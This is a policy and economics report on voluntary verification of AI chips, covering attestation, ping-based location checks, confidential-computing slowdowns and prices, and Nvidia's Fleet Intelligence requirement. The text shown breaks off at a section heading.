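# Market incentives for voluntary verification of AI computing hardware

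## What is verified, and who gains from it

Compute verification means checking claims about AI chips or their use with evidence beyond the operator's word. These chips are the processors that companies use to train and run AI models, and most are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American firm Nvidia. Most of the claims are simple, such as that a chip is still in Malaysia, that nobody has tampered with its software, that the company renting it has no Chinese parent, or that the chip ran weather simulations last month rather than training a large AI model.

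Such claims began to matter legally in 2022, when the United States started restricting exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and several other countries. Smugglers have moved chips there anyway, and legislators have looked for ways to find out where exported chips end up. A government can order companies to supply the evidence. Companies might also supply it voluntarily if verified hardware sold for more, or if customers who accepted checks could get chips that others could not. How strong these incentives are depends on what a check can prove, who pays for it and who gains from it.

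### From the designer to the government

The supply chain starts with the chip designer. Nvidia designs its chips and has them made by a contractor, mainly TSMC in Taiwan. A server maker builds the chips into complete machines and sells them, often through a distributor and a reseller, to a cloud provider. The cloud provider installs the machines in a data centre and rents out their computing time. Some cloud providers belong to very large companies with many other businesses, such as Amazon and Microsoft. Others, called neoclouds, mainly rent out AI chips. The cloud customer uses the chips over a network and has no physical access to them. The government is outside the chain. In the United States, the main agency involved is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls.

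The length of this chain helps smugglers. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that every sale in it creates an opportunity for diversion. Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Feldgoise warned that all such figures are uncertain because researchers have to extrapolate from the schemes that investigators happened to detect.

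Each party also knows something the others do not. The designer can recognise its own chips but often loses track of them after the first sale. The cloud provider knows where its machines are and who pays the bills. Only the customer knows for certain what its software does. BIS has an interest in all of this information but sees little of it directly.

### Attestation

Attestation is a signed statement, produced by a chip, that proves the chip's identity and the state of its firmware and software. (Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and controls it.) The technique rests on digital signatures. Whoever holds a private key can sign a message with it; anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. On Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that serves as the standard example in this literature, the process runs roughly like this:

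1. During manufacture, the maker fuses a secret key into the chip. The designer vouches for the matching public key.
2. When the chip starts, it loads only firmware that carries the designer's signature. Engineers call this secure boot.
3. A verifier, who may be the cloud customer, sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip returns a report containing that number and a digital fingerprint of its firmware and settings, all signed with its key.
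4. The verifier checks the signature, checks that the random number is the right one (so that nobody can pass off an old report as new) and compares the fingerprint with known good values.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys twenty mechanisms. It draws on earlier work by the research organisation RAND to describe the H100's fused keys, signed firmware and checked report.

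A valid report proves that a genuine chip is running known firmware. It does not by itself prove where the chip is, who is using it or what for. The customer no longer has to trust the cloud provider, but does have to trust the chip's designer, which issued the keys and signed the firmware. That is probably an improvement for an American hospital, but may not seem like one to a foreign government that distrusts American suppliers.

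### Location verification

Location verification means checking where a chip is, usually by timing its signed replies to servers at known places. The literature calls these servers landmarks and the technique "delay-based" or "ping-based" verification. A landmark sends the chip a challenge containing a fresh random number and measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive.

The reasoning from the clock to the map is short. If the reply takes a time *t*, the signal has covered the distance *d* between landmark and chip twice, and no signal travels faster than light. So

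*d* ≤ *c* × *t* / 2

where *c*, the speed of light, is about 300 km per millisecond. Each millisecond on the clock allows at most 150 km of distance. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* uses the example of a chip that should be in Malaysia. Put the landmark in Kuala Lumpur and suppose that the reply takes 4 milliseconds. The chip is then at most 600 km away. Mainland China is about 2,000 km from Kuala Lumpur at its nearest point, and a signal needs more than 13 milliseconds to get there and back. The chip cannot be there, whatever the paperwork says.

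Real signals take longer than light would in a straight line through a vacuum, because light in optical fibre moves at about two-thirds of its vacuum speed, cables take detours and network equipment adds delays. All of these make the chip look farther away than it is, so the upper limit on its distance still holds.

The location check works only because the reply must be signed with the chip's private key. Otherwise, a smuggler could ship the chip to China and leave an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur to answer in its place. The random number prevents anyone from preparing the reply in advance. Forwarding the challenge to China and the answer back does not help the smuggler either, since the forwarded messages need the same 13 milliseconds. The remaining option is to extract the key from the chip. James Petrie, a compute security specialist quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification”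 Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), notes that Nvidia's key is on the chip, where it is very small and hard to remove. The article concedes that the stakes might still tempt someone with highly specialised tools.

A smuggler can also slow the replies down. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, discusses such delay attacks over several pages. They help the smuggler less than one might expect, because a slow reply widens the area in which the chip might be, and as AI Frontiers points out, a chip that could be anywhere on Earth is itself a reason for suspicion. Only a fast reply can clear a chip, so an honest provider with a badly routed network may have to explain slow replies from chips that never moved.

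The precision of a location check depends on how near the landmarks are. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for mandatory checks, gives an accuracy of about 50 miles. If the calculation relies only on the speed of light as an upper limit, a single landmark could establish that only from a reply within about half a millisecond, so it would have to be in or near the same city as the hardware. Export enforcement can work with less precision. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that tracking would give a general, country-level location, and that even this was far more than BIS had.

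Satellite positioning can also locate chips, but its signals often fail to penetrate data-centre walls and are easy to fake. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) judged the main location methods by whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only ping-based checks and physical inspections passed; video inspections, mail-in inspections and inventory software did not. CSET favours a ping-based system, with inspectors following up its leads, but warns that such systems have significant shortcomings that policymakers have paid too little attention to.

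### Four objects of verification

A check might establish a chip's location, its integrity, the identity of its user or the nature of its workload. Engineers can deliver some of these proofs today but not others, and sellers of verified hardware can charge extra only for the ones that are available.

**Integrity** is the most mature. Attestation shows that a chip has integrity, meaning that it is genuine and nobody has altered its firmware or software. Cloud companies already sell this assurance as part of confidential computing, which runs a workload in a hardware-protected area that the machine's operator cannot read or alter, with attestation as proof. The protection can slow the work down, by an amount that varies with the workload. Ansari lists several successful attacks on Intel's SGX, an earlier protected area for ordinary processors, and notes that an attacker can sometimes infer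 secrets from a chip's power use or timing. The protection may therefore be enough for a bank but may not withstand a state that has physical possession of the machine.

In April 2026, Ansari rated software-based timing, a way to verify **location**, as "near-term", meaning that it needed engineering work but no new science. Ansari placed versions with strong tamper resistance further off, in research and development. The first rating is now partly out of date. According to Nvidia, by the end of November 2026 more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs were covered by Fleet Intelligence, a tool its customers use to verify the identity and location of their products. This shows that location reporting works at commercial scale, but not that the reports would withstand a determined smuggler. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* sets out a range of export checks that governments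 could put in place in about a year.

**The user's identity** has to be established from documents, because attestation can show which firmware a chip is running but not who owns the company that rents it. (In Nvidia's description of its tool, "identity" means the identity of the product.) Like a bank, a cloud provider has to check who the customer is, who ultimately owns it, and what it says it wants the chips for. Ansari finds this straightforward for a single provider. The weak point is coordination between providers, since a customer turned away by one can go to another, or split its work among several.

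BIS (2026) announced a rule in November to stop Chinese and other restricted companies from renting abroad the chips that they may not import. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, the rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. A large data centre can hold many thousands of such chips, so whether they need a licence may depend on where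 its customers and their parent companies are based. That information comes from corporate registers, and the hardware provides no evidence of it.

**The workload** is the hardest thing to verify. In a cooperative cloud, software can guess fairly well what a group of chips is doing. Ansari reports classifiers that used signs such as power draw and network traffic to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work. Proving what the chips are doing would need something like confidential computing across thousands of chips at once. Ansari, citing earlier work, says the H100 generation could not protect a job spread over several GPUs, though Nvidia had suggested that later chips would. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines what rival states would need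 in order to check each other's AI work. It concludes that states could probably evade the technical methods until research makes substantial progress. One unsolved problem is establishing what a program does when its author has tried to hide it.

### Two incentives

A verification premium is the extra price a buyer pays for hardware or cloud capacity because it is verified. Preferential access means that only those who accept verification can get certain chips, licences or quotas, or that they get them sooner. A premium requires a buyer who wants the proof, whereas preferential access only requires that somebody who controls supply wants it, such as a chip designer with more orders than it can fill or a government with licences to grant.

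Which incentives can work depends on what is being verified. A hospital that rents GPUs to analyse patient records has its own reasons to pay for proof that the cloud provider cannot read them. Baker and colleagues observe that some on-chip security features are already common because they improve cybersecurity, as one would expect when the buyer is also the one who benefits. A hospital may also care which country its data is stored in, but it seems to have little reason to pay more for proof that the chip was not smuggled.

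For checks that serve export control, the arguments in the literature are about access to export markets. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest that chip companies might adopt hardware-enabled mechanisms to gain customers. These mechanisms are features in a chip or its firmware that support checking or enforcing rules about the chip's use. A government that could see what exported chips were doing would have less reason to ban the exports. Baker and colleagues make the same point about revenue. O'Gara and colleagues caution that a government might need extremely high confidence before it relaxed existing controls. They think it more realistic that good location checks could discourage it from extending controls to the third countries through which smugglers work.

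That second possibility has already occurred. The November rule introduced licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and BIS cited the risk of diversion. Buyers with American headquarters or parent companies can avoid the requirement. Nobody knows whether widespread location checks would have prevented the rule, but sellers now have a concrete example of the market access they could lose.

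O'Gara and colleagues mention one gain unrelated to governments. Nvidia sells cheaper chips for gaming, and some customers have connected large numbers of them to train AI models, in breach of the terms of service. A designer that could detect this could keep its gaming and data-centre markets separate and its data-centre prices high, though buyers would hardly welcome it.

### Three meanings of "voluntary"

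People call verification voluntary in at least three situations, and they are not equally good evidence that the market rewards it.

A company has a free choice if nobody penalises it for taking the ordinary product instead of the verified one. For example, a bank chooses freely when it rents confidential computing because it wants its data protected. If many companies freely choose the verified product and pay more for it, there is a premium.

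Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would make Fleet Intelligence a condition of sale for neoclouds outside the United States. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud providers must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners. No law requires a neocloud to buy from Nvidia or seek partner status. But if it has no comparable source of chips, its consent mainly reflects its need for them rather than its view of being monitored.

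A company may also adopt verification because a law might require it. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require exported AI chips to have some mechanism for detecting diversion. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critique by a blogger without legal training, reported in mid-November that legislators were negotiating the Act's inclusion in the annual defence bill. The committee text that Rehman quotes gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. A firm that installs location checks in the meantime may be preparing to comply, or hoping that visible effort will soften the final text.

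The same act can be voluntary in different senses for different parties. Nvidia imposed its condition on neoclouds eleven days after the BIS rule took effect, while the bill was still under negotiation. The neoclouds had to accept the condition to buy from Nvidia. Nvidia itself was very likely responding to government pressure, although the timing does not prove this and Nvidia presents the step as part of its support for national security. Counting those neoclouds as proof of market demand would therefore be a mistake.

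### Who pays and who benefits

To prove that its chips have never left the building, an honest neocloud in Malaysia with a thousand Nvidia chips would have to install software, keep the chips reachable by outside servers, answer auditors' questions and investigate each late reply. The software may be free, as Martin (2026) says of Fleet Intelligence in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, but the neocloud would still have to pay staff to do this work. Its chips, and the computing its customers get, would be the same as before. The main beneficiary would be the American public, on whose behalf BIS could stop looking for those thousand chips in China and spend its investigators' time on the rest. In the Reuters report, Fist described the advantage similarly, as a way to separate chips that smugglers probably have not taken from those that deserve a closer look.

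Economists call a benefit to people outside a transaction a positive externality, and they expect markets to supply too little of whatever produces it. The neocloud would be rational to skip the checks unless somebody turned part of the public benefit into a private one. Preferential access does this by offering a faster licence or an earlier place in the queue for chips in return for the checks, which gives the neocloud a reason to pay for them regardless of its patriotism or its customers' preferences.

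The designer has mixed incentives. Somebody pays for each smuggled chip, so diversion does not obviously reduce the designer's sales, and checks that stop it might. Transformer reports that Nvidia also feared losing the trust of overseas customers after Chinese authorities questioned the security of its chips, and that it declined to endorse the Chip Security Act although its GPUs could already gather the necessary data. In July 2025 industry bodies called the bill's tracking requirements "burdensome" in a letter to Congress. The designer has to weigh these possible losses against the prospect of wider export bans, which would end its sales to entire countries.

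An adopter further down the chain has more drawbacks and benefits to weigh. It must install and run the checks, may lose some computing speed, and must disclose where its machines are and how many it has. Some foreign customers may leave because they suspect a back door or fear that a feature for locating chips will later be used to disable them. A provider that logs the position of every chip also creates evidence that could be used against it if one goes missing. The possible gains are a higher price, earlier or larger deliveries, easier licensing, cheaper audits and less risk of unknowingly violating the rules.

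An early adopter, meaning a firm that accepts verification before its competitors do and before the law requires it, starts paying immediately, while any gains come later. It may have to pay again if regulators choose a different technical standard. Its gains depend on whether customers value the proof, whether a supplier or an agency rewards it, and whether competitors erase its advantage by adopting the same checks a year later.

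## Prices of confidential and sovereign cloud computing

It is easiest to judge whether customers value proof about hardware in markets where they can already buy that proof. Confidential computing is the best case because Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud both rent out H100s with and without it, and the price difference is public. Sovereign and government-accredited clouds are a rougher test because they back their promises about location, staff or legal control mostly with contracts and audits rather than with evidence from a chip.

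The hourly price is only part of the cost of confidentiality, because a customer who pays the same hourly price for a slower machine pays more for each answer.

### From an attestation to the release of data

Suppose that a hospital wants a language model on a rented H100 to summarise patient records, and does not want the cloud provider's staff to be able to read them. It encrypts the records and leaves the key with a key-management service, together with a policy listing the hardware and software it will accept. The rest goes roughly like this:

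1. The hospital starts a confidential virtual machine, a share of a server that behaves like a separate computer. The processor encrypts this machine's memory with keys that the provider's own management software never holds.
2. The processor and the GPU each produce an attestation. In the set-up that Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe, the GPU releases the keys for its encrypted link to the processor only after these reports have passed.
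3. A verifier compares the reports with the hospital's policy. Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, gives the standard names for the roles: the machine is the "attester", and the hospital is the "relying party" because it relies on the verifier's answer.
4. If the reports pass, the key service sends the key to the virtual machine, which decrypts the records inside the protected area. If they fail, the records stay encrypted.

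How much a customer has to trust its cloud provider depends largely on who runs the key service. According to Microsoft's *About Azure confidential VMs*, Microsoft can own or manage the keys for the customer's convenience. A hospital that chose confidential computing so that it could check Microsoft would have to trust the company again if it accepted this option.

When Microsoft opened the H100 version to customers in November 2023, its *Preview* (2023) promised protection against "unauthorized operator access". In 2026 Microsoft named two groups that need the service: owners of AI models who want to keep the models' weights (the numbers that training produces) secret, and owners of sensitive data.

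### How much speed customers lose

Confidential computing barely slows the GPU's own calculations. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports that Nvidia's B300 ran a large matrix multiplication, the basic operation of AI, at 99.8% of its normal speed with the protection on. The delay comes from moving data between the virtual machine and the GPU. The processor has to encrypt the data it sends and copy it through memory that both sides can access, and transfers that would normally run in parallel have to queue. The sustained transfer rate from processor to GPU fell from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second.

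How much this matters depends on how often the software crosses that link. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step the processor sends the GPU a series of commands. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.5 microseconds per command on an ordinary B200 and 15.7 in confidential mode, about 12 more. With vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, a step took about 185 commands, so the added time per step was

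185 × 12.3 microseconds ≈ 2.3 milliseconds.

A confidential step took 6.8 milliseconds, compared with 4.5 for an ordinary one. Output fell by a third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second, although encryption used almost no processor time. The remedy is to bundle commands so that the processor sends far fewer of them, and to stop the program from waiting for each result.

Four groups have measured the loss on complete models. Asad and Grunseid switched the protection on and off on one server with eight B200s, with the same disks and models. Yin and Wang ran a similar test on a B300 and a smaller one on an H200, but most of their figures come from single runs because their access to the B300 ended. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, rented both versions of Azure's H100 machine and varied the length of the requests and how many the GPU handled at once. Wang,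 Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, ran two models on a single H100 in Google's Iowa data centre, first at a fixed rate of requests and then under rising load.

| Chip and software | Work | Loss of output | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, Azure | Answers, 7-billion-parameter model | 4–8% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| H100, Google | Answers, 7- and 30-billion-parameter models | 15% and 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
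| H200, default software | Answers, 27-billion-parameter model | 11% | Yin and Wang |
| One B200, default software | Answers, 8-billion-parameter model | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B200, modified software | Answers, 72-billion-parameter model | 0–6.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s, modified software | Long answers, 229-billion-parameter model | about 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | Training, models of 41 and 43 billion parameters | 10–19% | Asad and Grunseid |
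| One B300, default software | Answers, several models | 1–28% | Yin and Wang |

(Wang and colleagues report 17.7% and 21.1%, but they divide the lost output by the confidential figure. As shares of ordinary output the losses are the 15% and 17.5% in the table. The training figures are likewise converted from the longer time per step.)

The results of the two H100 tests differ by a factor of two or more, and no experiment isolates the reason. The tests used different host processors and models, and Wang and colleagues did not profile the machine closely enough to locate the delay. Wang and colleagues advise customers to reserve 15% to 25% more capacity and then test their own workload. The larger model also reached its limit sooner, at 32 simultaneous requests instead of about 40, so a customer who tested only under light load could buy too few machines.

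Newer, faster chips lose more performance if the software stays the same. Yin and Wang ran the same program on two Nvidia chips of the same generation, and it lost about 10% on the RTX Pro 6000 and about 26% on the faster B300. The B300 finishes its own work sooner and then waits for the same slow link.

A software change recovers much of this loss. By default, vLLM prepares the next step while the last results are still on their way back. In confidential mode the transfers cannot overlap, and trying to overlap them wastes time. Turning this feature off raised output on the B300 from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, against 4,522 on the ordinary machine. Yin and Wang put the remaining loss at about 1%, but they turned the feature off on both machines. A customer would leave it on in the ordinary machine, so choosing the confidential one would still reduce output by 9%. For one mixture-of-experts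 model, which activates only some of its parts for each token, the same comparison gives a loss of 19%, compared with the 5% that Yin and Wang report.

Asad and Grunseid modified the software itself, which brought the loss on one GPU close to zero. Their best result comes from a much larger model than the one that lost 39%, and a fixed delay would take up a smaller share of that model's longer computing steps even without the change. But they report that the change restored the time per token on a single GPU almost to its normal value, so the improvement looks real. In June 2026 the standard programs did not yet include the change. A bank with good engineers might therefore lose 1% to 3% of performance, while one that installs the default software might lose a third. Even after tuning, the loss is larger for short answers. On eight GPUs it was 14% for answers of 256 tokens and about 1% for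 answers of 2,048 tokens.

Yin and Wang work at Phala, which rents out confidential GPUs, and Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai. Both pairs have a reason to show that the losses are avoidable, though they also publish the poor results that customers get by default. They are less optimistic about training, during which the GPUs constantly exchange encrypted data. Asad and Grunseid regard that loss as a limit of the hardware.

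Attestation adds almost nothing to the slowdown from confidential computing. *EnclaveX* (2026) compared an ordinary machine with an H200, a confidential one, and a confidential one with an extra layer of software to manage attestation. The extra layer caused no measurable slowdown beyond that of confidential mode. A government that wanted only signed statements about a chip's identity and firmware could probably get them without slowing anyone's work, because the slowdown comes from encrypting the customer's work.

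### List prices

Microsoft charges nothing extra for a confidential H100 in its East US 2 region, where a direct comparison with the ordinary version is possible. CloudPrice's *Standard_NCC40ads_H100_v5*, a page on an independent price tracker, listed the confidential machine there at $6.98 an hour in November 2026. In December, CloudPrice's *Standard_NC40ads_H100_v5* listed the ordinary machine, which has the same memory and number of processors, at the same price. In its other three regions, the confidential machine was listed at $7.89 or $8.90. Neither figure matches any regional price for the ordinary machine, so the confidential one could cost more or less than the ordinary one there.

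For the same hourly price, the customer gets a somewhat worse machine. Microsoft does not support accelerated networking on the confidential version, and CloudPrice lists 30,000 disk operations per second for it, compared with 100,000 for the ordinary version. The confidential version is available in four regions, compared with 28 for the ordinary one. Microsoft's *NCads H100 v5-series* also lists an ordinary machine with two GPUs, while the only machine in the confidential series has one. Customers who choose the confidential version must value the protection, since they accept these drawbacks and a loss of speed. If the loss is the 4% to 8% that Chrapek and colleagues measured on these two machines, these customers pay 4% to 9% more per token, although Microsoft collects no more from them per hour.

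Google does add a surcharge. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM pricing* listed it in June 2026 as $0.98 per hour for the GPU, plus small amounts for each of the machine's 26 virtual processors and 234 gigabytes of memory:

$0.980 + 26 × $0.00255 + 234 × $0.000222 ≈ $1.10 an hour.

The tracker page *Google Compute Engine Machine Type a3-highgpu-1g* listed the ordinary machine at $11.06 in Iowa in the same month, so the surcharge was about 10%. On spot capacity, which Google sells at a discount and can take back at short notice, the surcharge was about $0.44 on $2.55, or 17%.

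Wang and colleagues ran their test on this type of machine, so the added cost of confidentiality per token can be calculated. The customer paid 10% more for 15% or 17.5% less output, so each token cost 29% or 33% more. Only about a third of that increase was revenue for Google, and the rest was lost computing time that earned nobody anything. Well-tuned software would bring the increase much closer to the 10% surcharge.

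The 10% is a genuine verification premium, but its size does not seem to depend on how strong the proof is. On one series of confidential machines without GPUs, Google offers two versions of AMD's protection. The newer one, SEV-SNP, adds safeguards against memory tampering, yet its surcharge in June 2026 was half that of the older one. Microsoft eliminated the premium on its earlier confidential machines. It cut the price of one series by 37% from June 2021 (*General availability*, 2021) and by up to another 33% from January 2022 (*Announcing price reductions for Azure confidential computing*, 2022), which left "no premium" over general-purpose machines per physical processor core. Microsoft explicitly intended the second cut to remove the difference, so it was not just part of the general fall in cloud prices. Microsoft may have concluded that customers expect security as part of the product.

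Specialist providers do not generally charge high prices for confidential computing either. In May 2026 Phala asked $3.50 an hour for a confidential H200 on demand and $2.30 on a six-month commitment; a confidential B200 cost $3.80. Google's ordinary H100, an older chip than either, cost about three times as much in June. Prices differ between clouds by far more than any surcharge for confidentiality. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks GPU rental, put the market price of an ordinary H100 between $2.00 and $2.82 in March 2026. Scarcity also seems to affect prices more than security does. According to Phala's *GPU TEE Marketplace*, a confidential B300 cost $8.50 per GPU-hour on a one-month rental in June, more than three times Phala's monthly rate for an H200 in May, although Phala itself rates the B300 at only 1.7 times the H200 for running language models. (TEE stands for "trusted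 execution environment", another name for the protected area.) Phala includes the confidential features in its prices, so one cannot tell what it would charge without them.

Competition from confidential CPUs also limits what a provider can charge for confidential GPUs. Chrapek and colleagues compared the H100 with Intel server CPUs that have similar protection, using Google's spot prices for the CPUs. For a small model handling only a few requests at a time, the GPU cost up to twice as much per token. At 128 simultaneous requests, the costs were equal. A hospital with a modest workload may therefore not need a verified AI chip, though the comparison deserves some caution because Intel supplied hardware and part of the funding.

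### Sovereign and accredited clouds

The operator of a sovereign cloud promises that data will stay in a certain country, that only local staff can access it, or that foreign courts and agencies have no legal authority over the operator. An accredited cloud has passed a government's security review. In the United States the main review is FedRAMP, which covers cloud services for federal agencies.

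Prices for the same machine already vary by location. In June 2026 Google's ordinary one-GPU machine cost $11.06 an hour in Iowa, $12.17 in Belgium, $13.05 in Frankfurt, $14.07 in the Netherlands and $15.83 in Tokyo. Frankfurt was 18% more expensive than Iowa, a larger gap than the surcharge for confidentiality. The difference probably reflects local costs and demand. A fair comparison of sovereign and ordinary services therefore has to use the same chip in the same country. Comparing a sovereign service in Germany with an ordinary one in Iowa would count that 18% as a sovereignty premium even if the sovereign operator charged nothing extra.

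A German hospital that rents computing in a Frankfurt data center when it could use one in Iowa pays $1.99 more an hour. At least some customers accept the higher price for legal reasons rather than for faster responses, but they have only the provider's word for where the hardware is. A signed location check could give them evidence, but it is unclear whether the hospital would pay extra for one, because a contract with a large company may already satisfy its lawyers.

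Confidential computing can partly replace a sovereign cloud. Ruiloba Portilla argues that American clouds could attract foreign customers more easily if they could prove that the operator cannot read customers' data. The nationality of the operator's staff would then matter less. But a foreign government could still order the operator to switch the service off, and the chip's designer is usually American too. European customers who want to keep their data local and use a confidential H100 have at most one Azure region to choose from, since at least three of the four that offer the machine are in the United States.

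Accreditation has a different cost structure. To get through FedRAMP, a provider has to document its security controls, pay an independent assessor to test them and keep reporting afterwards. Much of this costs about the same for a small cloud as for a large one. If the yearly cost is *F*, and the provider rents out *N* GPUs for *h* hours a year each, the cost per GPU-hour is

*F* / (*N* × *h*).

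To illustrate, if verification cost a provider a fixed $2 million a year and each GPU were rented for 6,000 hours a year, a neocloud with 500 GPUs would have to recover 67 cents per GPU-hour, roughly a quarter to a third of SemiAnalysis's market price for an H100. A provider with 50,000 GPUs would have to recover less than a cent. Large fixed costs therefore favour the biggest clouds, which can absorb them without raising prices. A small provider would need either a substantial premium or customers it could not otherwise reach.

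Under FedRAMP, federal agencies generally have to use authorised cloud services for their data, so an unauthorised provider cannot win their business by charging less. A higher price for a government cloud would therefore be weak evidence of how much its customers value proof, because they cannot freely choose an unverified product and the rules leave fewer sellers to compete. Accredited clouds are better evidence that preferential access can motivate verification, since providers accept expensive checks when a large buyer will not deal with them otherwise.

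### The argument that verification creates trust

A surcharge of 10% at one cloud and none at another is modest. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, an essay by Ammann and Dalrymple published by IFP (the Institute for Progress), expects more from verification. It compares today's AI market to the used-car market before the odometer, when buyers hesitated because only sellers knew how worn a car was. Once sellers could prove the mileage, the market thrived. The essay argues that AI developers likewise want to make credible claims about their models, data-centre operators want to prove that nobody has altered the work they host, and customers want to know that they are getting the model they were promised. It argues that proof has commercial value because it would remove the distrust that keeps AI out of sensitive uses.

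The argument is strongest for claims about the product. For example, Ruiloba Portilla notes that an AI company could quietly replace the model a customer pays for with a cheaper one, and the customer would have no reliable way to notice. This is nearly the same as the odometer problem. An attestation that identified the model would protect the buyer and let an honest seller charge more for a better model. People do buy confidential computing, which addresses a similar worry about the operator.

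However, Ammann and Dalrymple give no sales figures for the demand they describe, and the prices above suggest that buyers want this kind of proof but won't pay much for it. They also concede that companies are unlikely to build the full technology on their own, especially in time for the next few years of data-centre construction. They think none of the usual firms has the right mix of skills, resources and incentives, and they propose a public programme of about $30 million over three years to develop a prototype that industry could then take over. Their belief that verification would be valuable once it existed is therefore compatible with the market never paying to develop it.

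### Verification for the customer and of the customer

The main objection to their argument is that customers and regulators often want evidence about different parties. The hospital in the earlier example pays for evidence about the cloud, but an export-control agency often wants evidence about the hospital, such as who owns it and what it runs on the chips. Few customers would pay more for hardware that provides evidence about them, just as few would pay more for a rental car because it had an odometer, which the rental company reads to charge for extra miles.

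Confidential computing can make this second kind of verification harder. A cloud provider that cannot read its customers' data also cannot inspect their programs. Asad and Grunseid found that Nvidia's tool for recording GPU activity turns off detailed tracing in confidential mode to avoid leaking protected data. Power use can still be measured from outside, but confidential mode changes it. In one test, the GPU drew 543 watts instead of 687 because it spent more time waiting. Classifiers that recognise AI training from power and network traffic would probably need retraining for confidential machines.

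A customer can choose to show its attestation to a third party. Ruiloba Portilla points out that this could prove what code ran on a machine without revealing the data. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025) notes that confidential computing already allows such proofs on a limited scale for low-sensitivity work. But the customer has to agree, and needs a reason to. It can also show the attestation for an innocent job without disclosing the machines it rents elsewhere.

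The objection applies to some checks more than others, because the government does not always suspect the customer. If a Malaysian data centre is secretly shipping its GPUs to China, the suspect is the operator, and the operator's customers have their own reasons to want it checked. An American AI company running its models there wants to know that the chips are genuine, that nobody has altered their firmware and that its weights cannot leak. The customer and the government can therefore both want checks on location and integrity, but their interests diverge over checks on the customer's identity and workload.

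The same pattern appears in the components:

| Component | Use to the cloud customer | Use to a government |
|---|---|---|
| Signing key and attestation | Checks the machine before releasing data | Recognises a genuine chip and its firmware |
| Encrypted links between GPUs | Protects models too large for one GPU | Helps to verify a large training run |
| Servers that time a chip's replies | Confirms the country, if the customer cares | Detects diverted chips |
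| Tamper-proof enclosure | Protects against an operator with physical access | Stops the owner from extracting the key |
| Extra processor that enforces usage rules | Little, unless the customer must prove compliance | Limits or licenses certain workloads |
| Records of the customer's ownership | None; the customer gives up privacy | Finds restricted buyers |

Commercial demand has already paid for most of what the first two rows require. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) attribute confidential computing to customers' demand for the security of their models and data, and hope that this demand will develop part of the technology that governance needs. Nvidia has since extended the protection to work spread over several GPUs. Asad and Grunseid ran models on eight protected B200s, and Yin and Wang tested protected pairs of B300s. On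 a B300 server, the cloud provider controls the software that routes traffic between the GPUs, and Yin and Wang found that the customer cannot yet check this software by attestation. Both customers and governments would like to see that gap closed.

Commercial customers are less likely to pay for the enclosure and the rule-enforcing processor. The typical bank worries about a dishonest employee at the cloud provider or an intruder in its software, not about an owner who can take the chip to a laboratory. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thinks industry has laid an important foundation, but would be surprised if industry reached the level of security that states demand in arms control. The most likely exception is AI developers who place valuable model weights in foreign data centres, because the operators there also have physical access to the chips.

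The premium for confidentiality is large enough that it could pay for the rest of verification. At $1.10 an hour, an H100 rented continuously for a year brings in about $9,600 in surcharges, so some 3,100 such chips would cover the $30 million that Ammann and Dalrymple want for their programme. But Google collects the surcharge, while Nvidia would have to change the chip, and neither gains from spending the money on checks that its customers did not ask for. Competition also limits the amount, since a cloud that charged confidential customers for a governance feature could lose them to one that did not, and Microsoft already charges them nothing extra.

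Buyers of confidential computing pay for the keys and attestation that a basic location check would also use, so the check itself needs little more than software and a few servers. The remaining cost may be low enough that a hardware designer willing to offer the check could do so without charging any customer a premium. The enclosure and the extra processor would still need a government to fund or require them.

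## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence: from free option to condition of supply

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software monitors data-centre chips and can help to locate them. It is free, and until late 2026 it was optional. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use it. Uptake during the optional period gives some idea of how many customers accept tracking when it comes with something useful, and the November announcement shows that wider use took a requirement.

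### From an optional dashboard to a requirement

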